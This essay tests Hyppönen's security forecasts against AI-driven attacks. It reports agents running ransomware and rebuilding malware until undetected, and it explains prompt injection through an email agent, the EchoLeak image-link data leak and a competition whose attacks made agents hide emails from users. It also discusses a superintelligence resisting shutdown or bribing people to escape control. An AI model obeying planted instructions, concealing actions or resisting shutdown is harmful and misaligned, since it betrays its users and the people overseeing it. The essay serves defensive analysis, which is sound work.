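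Within a year, criminals and lone activists were working in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyberattacks it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people set the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. One criminal group, probably affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters, took login data for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A French-speaking activist working alone attacked European political parties and media, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such attacks are.

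A Russian espionage operation in the same report comes closest to what Hyppönen described in 2019. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware. If one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The agents did this on the attackers' side, so the malware did not rewrite itself, but the effect for a defender is much the same.

Malware that uses a language model has also reached real victims. In August 2025, malware called s1ngularity looked for AI programming assistants on the computers it infected and made them search for passwords and other secrets. Markovic puts the damage at about 20,000 files from 225 victims. The attack came more than a year and a half after Hyppönen said his three worms existed only on GitHub.

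The fully automated campaign, his top threat for 2024, took longer still. In late June 2026 the security firm Sysdig found a ransomware attack by an AI agent, which it named JadePuffer. The agent broke in, stole passwords and encrypted a company's production database. TNW's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) described an attack carried out from start to finish without a human operator. But ITPro reported that the attack still needed human involvement, and CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reported that the agent did not accomplish every step, so "mostly automated" is the safer description.

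According to TNW, JadePuffer's victim could not have recovered its data by paying the ransom, because the agent had wiped the data. The cybercrime unicorns depend on a reputation for keeping their word, and an agent that destroys the data it is holding for ransom would ruin that reputation.

Kaye, an analyst, told Zorz in November 2026 that, as far as she knew, she had not examined any malware written entirely by AI in her current job. However, she works mainly on advertising fraud, and she may have seen some without knowing it, because compiling removes the tidy comments that give away AI-written code.

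Hyppönen correctly predicted the direction of events but repeatedly expected them too early. The "year or two" he gave criminals in 2022 to start using AI ended in August 2024. The Chinese campaign came 13 months after that date, and JadePuffer came 22 months after it. These are the first documented cases, and earlier ones may have gone unnoticed. His forecasts also look more accurate if a scammer who writes messages with a chatbot counts as a criminal using AI, though in 2019 and 2022 he had treated AI mainly as a way to automate malware and botnets.

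His explanation holds up better than his dates. The tools did become easy enough for people with little training to use. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that dangerous attackers now differ from the rest in how well they coordinate AI, not in technical skill. The argument about legal jobs looks weaker. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group in Anthropic's 2026 report were undergraduates, and one of them was hacking while applying for a legitimate job in offensive operations at a security company.

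He also did not foresee in 2022 that attackers would use general-purpose models belonging to American companies. He was thinking of gangs that built their own systems with machine learning software. Using someone else's model is easier, but it lets the model's owner see the attack and cut the attacker off. Hyppönen made this point to TNW about the three worms, which depended on OpenAI's servers. He warned that it would not apply to a model that anyone could download. PromptLock, experimental ransomware that Markovic describes, got its code from a model of this kind. Bans have limits even for closed models, because some of the attackers Anthropic found were using access stolen from its customers.

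### The defenders' head start

In 2023 Hyppönen hoped that defenders' long experience with automation would protect them. His company had been detecting malware automatically for 18 years, and he told Baillie Gifford that doing the same work manually would take 100,000 researchers. Attackers were still working by hand. If a security company blocked their website during the night, they noticed in the morning and set up another one. Hyppönen compared this to table tennis between a robot and a person. He hoped the defenders' robot would still be faster once the attackers had one too, but he told Forcepoint that nobody would know until it happened.

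The Russian group's agents are such a robot. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their malware, which forced the attackers to spend time and money on new versions. If agents can produce a new version as soon as somebody detects the old one, attackers save most of that time and money. Anthropic adds that this is true "at least in theory", and it does not report that defenders had actually failed to keep up.

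Microsoft (2026) writes in its annual *Digital Defense Report* that AI has shortened the security cycle from days to minutes for both attackers and defenders, but it expects attackers to benefit first. Attackers now typically turn a newly discovered vulnerability into a working attack in well under 24 hours, while organisations take much longer to install fixes, so Microsoft expects known but unrepaired flaws to pile up for several years. According to Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, Microsoft also says that attackers are using existing methods, only faster and on a larger scale. Microsoft sells security products and recommends investing in AI-based defences, so it has some interest in a gloomy forecast.

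Hyppönen remained more hopeful in a 2026 ICTbusiness interview, *In the Age of AI, Drones and Ubiquitous Software*. He says that attackers have almost always had the upper hand, but that generative AI may be a rare exception, with attackers slightly behind. His evidence is that practically all security companies are investing heavily in generative AI, but that doesn't show whether they are ahead of attackers.

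He and Microsoft may be describing different parts of defenders' work. A security company can recognise new malware and block it for all its customers within minutes, without asking them to do anything. But it can't make a hospital install an update, and its malware detection is of little use against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. So defenders could still be ahead at recognising malware while falling behind overall. In an open letter with more than 100 signatories, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, OpenAI, Anthropic and others warned that the time to prepare is short, so they evidently think there is still some left.

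### Superintelligence

The book's largest claim about AI is about recursive self-improvement, in a passage that Tredger (2023) quotes in *AI to render humans 'second most intelligent creations'*. An AI that can program is itself made of code, Hyppönen writes, so it could study itself and write a better version, which would write a better one in turn. "Quite soon", people would no longer understand even the basics of how the AI worked. They would be the second most intelligent creatures on the planet, and their existence might be at risk. They could not count on switching the AI off, because it could anticipate their every move and make sure it survived.

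Hyppönen's reason for the first step only partly fits today's systems. A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers that training has adjusted, so no programmer, human or AI, can improve it much by editing code. An AI could still write better training software and design better experiments, but it would then need chips, data and time to train its successor. Hyppönen also doesn't explain why each improvement should make the next one easy to find. The improvements might get smaller, or each might take longer than the last.

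Hyppönen asserts without argument that people would stop understanding an AI that improves itself, but this has largely come true without any self-improvement. In March 2023 he told Baillie Gifford that AI systems were already becoming black boxes.

His argument that machines will overtake people comes from the interviews. He told Baillie Gifford that computers will eventually be able to simulate a human brain, and later run the simulation a thousand or a billion times faster. He told Forcepoint that no law requires intelligence to come from "meat", and that development has no reason to stop at the human level. This is a good argument that superintelligence is possible. It is much less useful for predicting when, and it doesn't establish his further claim that superintelligence would follow "right after" human-level AI.

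The last step is the weakest, because Hyppönen assumes that the AI would want to survive and the quoted passage gives no reason why it should. The usual argument is that a system can't achieve its goal if somebody switches it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to prevent that. With this argument added, the step is reasonable, but it still depends on the AI pursuing its goals single-mindedly. Nobody can check Hyppönen's further claim that the AI would protect itself in ways "we couldn't even imagine".

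He was more concrete with Forcepoint, saying that a self-aware superhuman intelligence is frightening, but one with a billion dollars is worse because it could bribe people to get whatever it wanted. He added that it would probably be good at making money too. He therefore wants the law to bar AI systems from owning property. This would remove one way for an AI to escape control, provided that no person or company was willing to hold the money for it.

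In January 2024 Hyppönen told TNW that the systems people build must understand humanity and share its long-term interests. That answers his argument better than a ban on AI owning property, because if nobody can reliably switch off a superintelligence, people's safety depends on its goals.

His estimate of when all this might happen changed in less than a year. In March 2023 Baillie Gifford reported his view that the danger was probably "decades or hundreds of years" away, although he admitted in the same interview that ChatGPT had learned to find bugs much faster than he expected. Later that year he told Forcepoint that he would see human-level AI in his lifetime. By January 2024, aged 54, he said he would see superintelligence in his lifetime too.

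AI systems have since taken over much of the work that the first step depends on. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing a securities filing, that Claude had written over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models, and people still supervised the work, so the AI was not yet building its successor alone. But Hyppönen's argument begins with an AI that can program, which he called "an interesting thought" in the book, and four years later such systems were doing most of the programming at a company that makes them. A wait of centuries now looks very unlikely, though these figures don't show whether the later steps will follow.

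### The mistake Hyppönen admitted

In 2023, Forcepoint asked Hyppönen whether he still believed everything in the book. He said he had made "one big mistake", which he didn't think he could have avoided. He had written that history would remember his generation as the first to go online. About 18 months after finishing the manuscript, he thought history might instead remember them as the first to gain access to artificial intelligence, and he said this seemed more likely every day.

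He soon became more certain. In 2023 he told ITWeb's magazine *Brainstorm* that the AI revolution "might be bigger" than the internet revolution, and in January 2024 he told TNW that it would be. In the Forcepoint interview, Hyppönen also explained that AI had to come after the internet, because the internet turned books, newspapers and conversations into data that a machine could learn from. Early internet users wrote much of that data.

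## Whether the law holds for AI systems

Hyppönen's AI forecasts are mostly about what criminals, defenders or the machines themselves will do. He has said much less about whether an attacker can turn an AI system against its user.

Hyppönen came close to applying his law to AI in Johannesburg in June 2023. Tredger reports that he told a security conference to treat any connected smart device as vulnerable, and added, "If it's programmable, it's hackable." But when he discussed AI, he talked about machines outgrowing human control, not about people attacking them. The same month, The Cyber Express asked him whether somebody could manipulate an AI. He agreed that this was possible and said the technology had room to improve, but he doesn't seem to have mentioned his law.

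A TNW journalist may have been the first to connect Hyppönen's Law to AI by name, remarking in January 2024 that people could get into serious trouble if it applied to superintelligent machines, but giving no reason to think it did. Hyppönen repeated the law in his August 2025 keynote at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Grunwald (2025), in *Black Hat*, says it applies "from the smartwatch to the smart city". Gonzales (2025), in *Black Hat 2025*, reports that Hyppönen described AI as one of the few areas where defenders may be ahead. Analysts from the research firm Forrester applied the law to the IoT and industrial equipment. In 2026 Hyppönen told ICTbusiness that "Every smart technology is a new attack surface", but his examples were coffee machines and security cameras.

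No one seems to have published an argument that the law holds for language models, though people have used the slogan. The Johannesburg wording suggests an argument. Reprogramming a camera takes code, but anyone who can give text to a language model can program it, to some extent, in plain English. If programmable things are hackable, a language model that reads messages from strangers should be very hackable.

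### An agent that manages email

Suppose someone connects an AI agent to their mailbox so that it can summarise new messages, look up old ones and send replies. A stranger emails an instruction for the agent to find confidential messages and forward them. When the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the agent reads the stranger's email with the rest and may follow the instruction. This attack is called prompt injection. An attacker plants text in what a language model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction.

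Prompt injection works because the model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text it processes. That sequence includes the developer's rules, the owner's request and every email the model reads. Simon Willison, a software developer who helped coin the term "prompt injection" in 2022, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from.

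Telephone networks once had a similar problem, Bruce Schneier writes in his 2024 Schneier on Security essay *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*. In the 1960s, AT&T's switches received commands over the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into a pay phone could call for free. AT&T could change the tones, but the trick stopped working only when a new system in the 1980s sent commands over a separate channel. Schneier thinks engineers can't yet make the same separation in language models, because people want what a model reads to affect what it does. For example, an agent can't answer an email properly unless the email's contents influence its reply.

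Schneier and Barath Raghavan offer another comparison in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026). A drive-through customer orders a meal and tells the worker to hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker hears both requests through the same window but refuses the second, so a shared channel can't fully explain why prompt injection works. The worker knows what customers may ask for and stops when something feels wrong. Schneier and Raghavan argue that language models reduce such context to similarity between texts, and that their training makes them overconfident and too eager to please.

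People aren't immune either. Schneier and Raghavan mention a phone scammer who posed as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. They call prompt injection "unsolvable", but later write that nobody knows whether a model with a single channel could be immune, which is easier to defend.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. The email agent meets all three. If its mailbox held nothing private, the stranger's instruction could still take effect, but there would be nothing worth stealing. If the agent read only messages its owner had written, the instruction would never reach it. If it couldn't send anything out, it might still collect the confidential messages, but the stranger would never receive them.

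An email agent is of little use without private data or incoming mail, so the practical choice is to stop it from sending data out. Willison says vendors have usually responded to reported leaks this way. Blocking this is difficult because an agent can leak data without sending an email.

Kaspersky describes EchoLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated in 2025 on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The victim received a long email that looked like guidance for a new employee but also contained commands for the assistant. When the victim later asked Copilot certain questions, its answer included an image link with confidential information in its address. When the victim's browser tried to load the image, it sent that information to an outside server. The researchers also got past Microsoft's tools for checking Copilot's inputs and outputs.

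In May 2026 Willison described a similar flaw in another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork. Its agents could send email to the user's own inbox without asking for approval. These messages could contain external images, so opening a message could leak links for downloading the user's files.

EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and thieves seem to have been slow to make much money from such flaws. Willison told The Economist in September 2025 that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way, as he notes in *Why AI systems might never be secure*.

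### How often the attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates from a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent used tools such as email, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen, and the attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read.

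In the email scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages. The attacker writes a fake marketing email meant to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack normally counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it.

About 3% of the attempts succeeded, or 8,648 attacks. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and on Opus in 13 of them.

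Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn, because the participants saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to cause. A stranger sending an email would usually know neither. But the rates leave out most attacks that did the harm but left a clue, and real attackers can also try again. If every email had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and somebody may notice the early ones, but emails cost almost nothing. Willison therefore gives a failing grade even to a defence that stops 99% of attacks.

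The email scenario also shows a limit of the trifecta, which describes data theft but not sabotage. The attacker wants the owner to miss a deadline, so the agent doesn't have to send anything out. In 2026, OpenAI introduced a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that limits outgoing network requests. Willison approves because the limits don't depend on an AI's judgement. They help prevent data theft, but OpenAI warns that planted text can still affect the behaviour and accuracy of ChatGPT's answers.

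### Where the law fits and where its explanation fails

Hyppönen told ICTbusiness that a device becomes smarter but also more hackable each time it gains functions and connections. This fits the email agent well, because connecting it to a calendar, a browser and the front-door lock gives strangers new places to plant text and new things to misuse. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes attacks that start with a calendar invitation and take control of smart home devices, and others in which an infected email assistant forwards the malicious text to all its user's contacts.

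Willison's conditions are more useful than the law to someone setting up an agent, because they show which connection to leave out. Each new connection adds a little risk under the law, but according to the trifecta, an agent that meets only two of the conditions can't leak private data to a stranger, and one more connection can make that theft possible.

AI systems also have ordinary vulnerabilities. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that hundreds of servers for OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, were exposed online, much like the control panels for ski lifts and furnaces that F-Secure's researchers had found years earlier. Grunwald describes how researchers from the security company Wiz broke out of an Nvidia container, software that keeps customers' programs apart in AI data centres, and captured other customers' data at some providers. Hyppönen and Nyman's 2017 account covers such cases,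 since updates and more careful administrators can fix them.

Their account doesn't cover prompt injection, which is neither a technical problem in their sense nor clearly a people problem. Updates can close a particular leak or make a model more resistant, but no update so far has removed the underlying flaw. The email agent's owner may have done nothing wrong, having only asked for a summary of the mail. Hyppönen's 2026 explanation, that coders make mistakes and bugs follow, doesn't fit either, because the agent's code can be free of bugs and still pass the stranger's instruction to the model.

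The cause is closer to a design decision to let one model meet all three of Willison's conditions. Vendors often make that decision, but users also make it when they combine tools from different sources, and Willison warns that vendors can't protect them then. Calling this a people problem would be harsh, since the products encourage users to connect as much as possible.

Asking the owner to approve each risky step is a poor remedy. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, which Willison discusses, 1,053 paid developers worked with a programming agent that regularly asked for permission. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic says that its automatic check would have blocked 89% of these commands. The company was promoting that check, but the low figure for people is believable,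 since people often click OK on cookie notices without reading them. Dziemian and colleagues recommend restricting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text from steering them. These measures don't depend on the owner's attention.

### The two meanings of "smart"

Hyppönen and Nyman defined a smart thing as a connected one, while people who call an AI system smart usually mean that it is capable. A simple light bulb meets their definition if it is connected, but a capable language model on a computer with no network does not. The law applies to the email agent because of its code and connections, so it does not imply that a more capable model must be easier to attack.

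Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks on each model succeeded with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Contrary to Hyppönen's Law, higher-scoring models tended to be harder to attack, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within Anthropic's Claude family, the rate fell from 1.3% for the smallest model to 0.5% for the most capable. The researchers conclude that a developer's training methods affect vulnerability more than capability does.

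Newer models seem to resist attacks better. When the researchers replayed 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. In the summer of 2026, Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with its automatic check switched on. None of the 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded.

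That is an impressive result and a big change from August 2025, when Schneier wrote, in a passage Willison quotes, that no AI agents were secure against such attacks. But a true success rate of about 0.4% could plausibly produce no successes in 720 attempts, even if the attempts were independent. The test also covered programming, not email, and it measured the models together with the safeguards around them. Willison would like more independent confirmation. He doubts that any check would catch a project whose ordinary-looking setup instructions make the agent install a package that itself steals the data.

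Capability may still increase the danger indirectly, because people trust a more capable agent with more. An agent that falls for a tenth as many attacks could do more damage overall if its owner has given it access to a bank account. Schneier and Raghavan think an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. Their secure drive-through agent would know only about ordering food and refer everything else to a manager. The competition doesn't test this idea, since it didn't compare general-purpose models with narrow ones.

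### AI that finds and removes flaws

AI could also weaken the law by making other software less vulnerable. Hyppönen told ICTbusiness that new models can find unknown vulnerabilities faster than people can. He called this "great and awful at the same time" because both defenders and attackers can use the models. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) describes a "deluge" of vulnerabilities that AI models are finding and exploiting.

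Many of these flaws had presumably been there for years, so the increase in recorded flaws doesn't mean that software got worse. Developers also can't fix a flaw until someone finds it. Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, but if that share stays the same, doubling the number of recorded flaws doubles the number exploited.

Such a share also counts flaws, not victims, and a single flaw in widely used software can matter more than thousands of others. In October 2026, newly discovered flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, led to a surge in hacking. Häggström (2026), in *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster*, traces the surge to the hacking abilities of AI models and calls those days probably the worst ever for cybersecurity. Häggström wrote this during the events, so that ranking may not last.

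Machine-checked proofs go further than finding flaws one at a time. A test shows that a program works on the inputs somebody tried, while a proof can cover every input of a certain kind, and a separate program checks each step. Writing such proofs by hand is extremely slow. Proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct took about 20 person-years of expert work. AI could greatly reduce the work needed to write such proofs.

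These proofs are the best reason to think the law could become less true, because they rule out whole classes of attack, which no number of updates can do. But each proof covers only the properties that somebody stated. A proof might show that a software library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it wouldn't cover larger inputs, other kinds of error or the rest of a product that uses the library. A camera built entirely from proven libraries could therefore still ship with a default password.

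Such proofs would not stop prompt injection either. Even if the email program had no memory errors and delivered the stranger's message perfectly, the agent would still obey it. To prove the agent itself safe, somebody would have to define precisely which instructions it should follow, and then prove that the model, which is made up of billions of numbers, follows only those. A more realistic aim is to prove that the software around the model never lets private data out, whatever the model does.

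Much existing software will get neither proofs nor repairs. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* describes an optimistic future in which AI agents on a network continuously look for flaws and patch them. But if defenders can't reliably patch old software, attackers will concentrate on it. Many of the cameras and recorders that Hyppönen warned about are difficult or impossible to update.

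AI agents that check other people's code for security problems are also vulnerable. Research by the AI Now Institute shows that attackers can turn agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI against users who rely on them for this. The agent has to read the code to check it, and a prompt injection in that code can make the agent run malicious code on the user's system.
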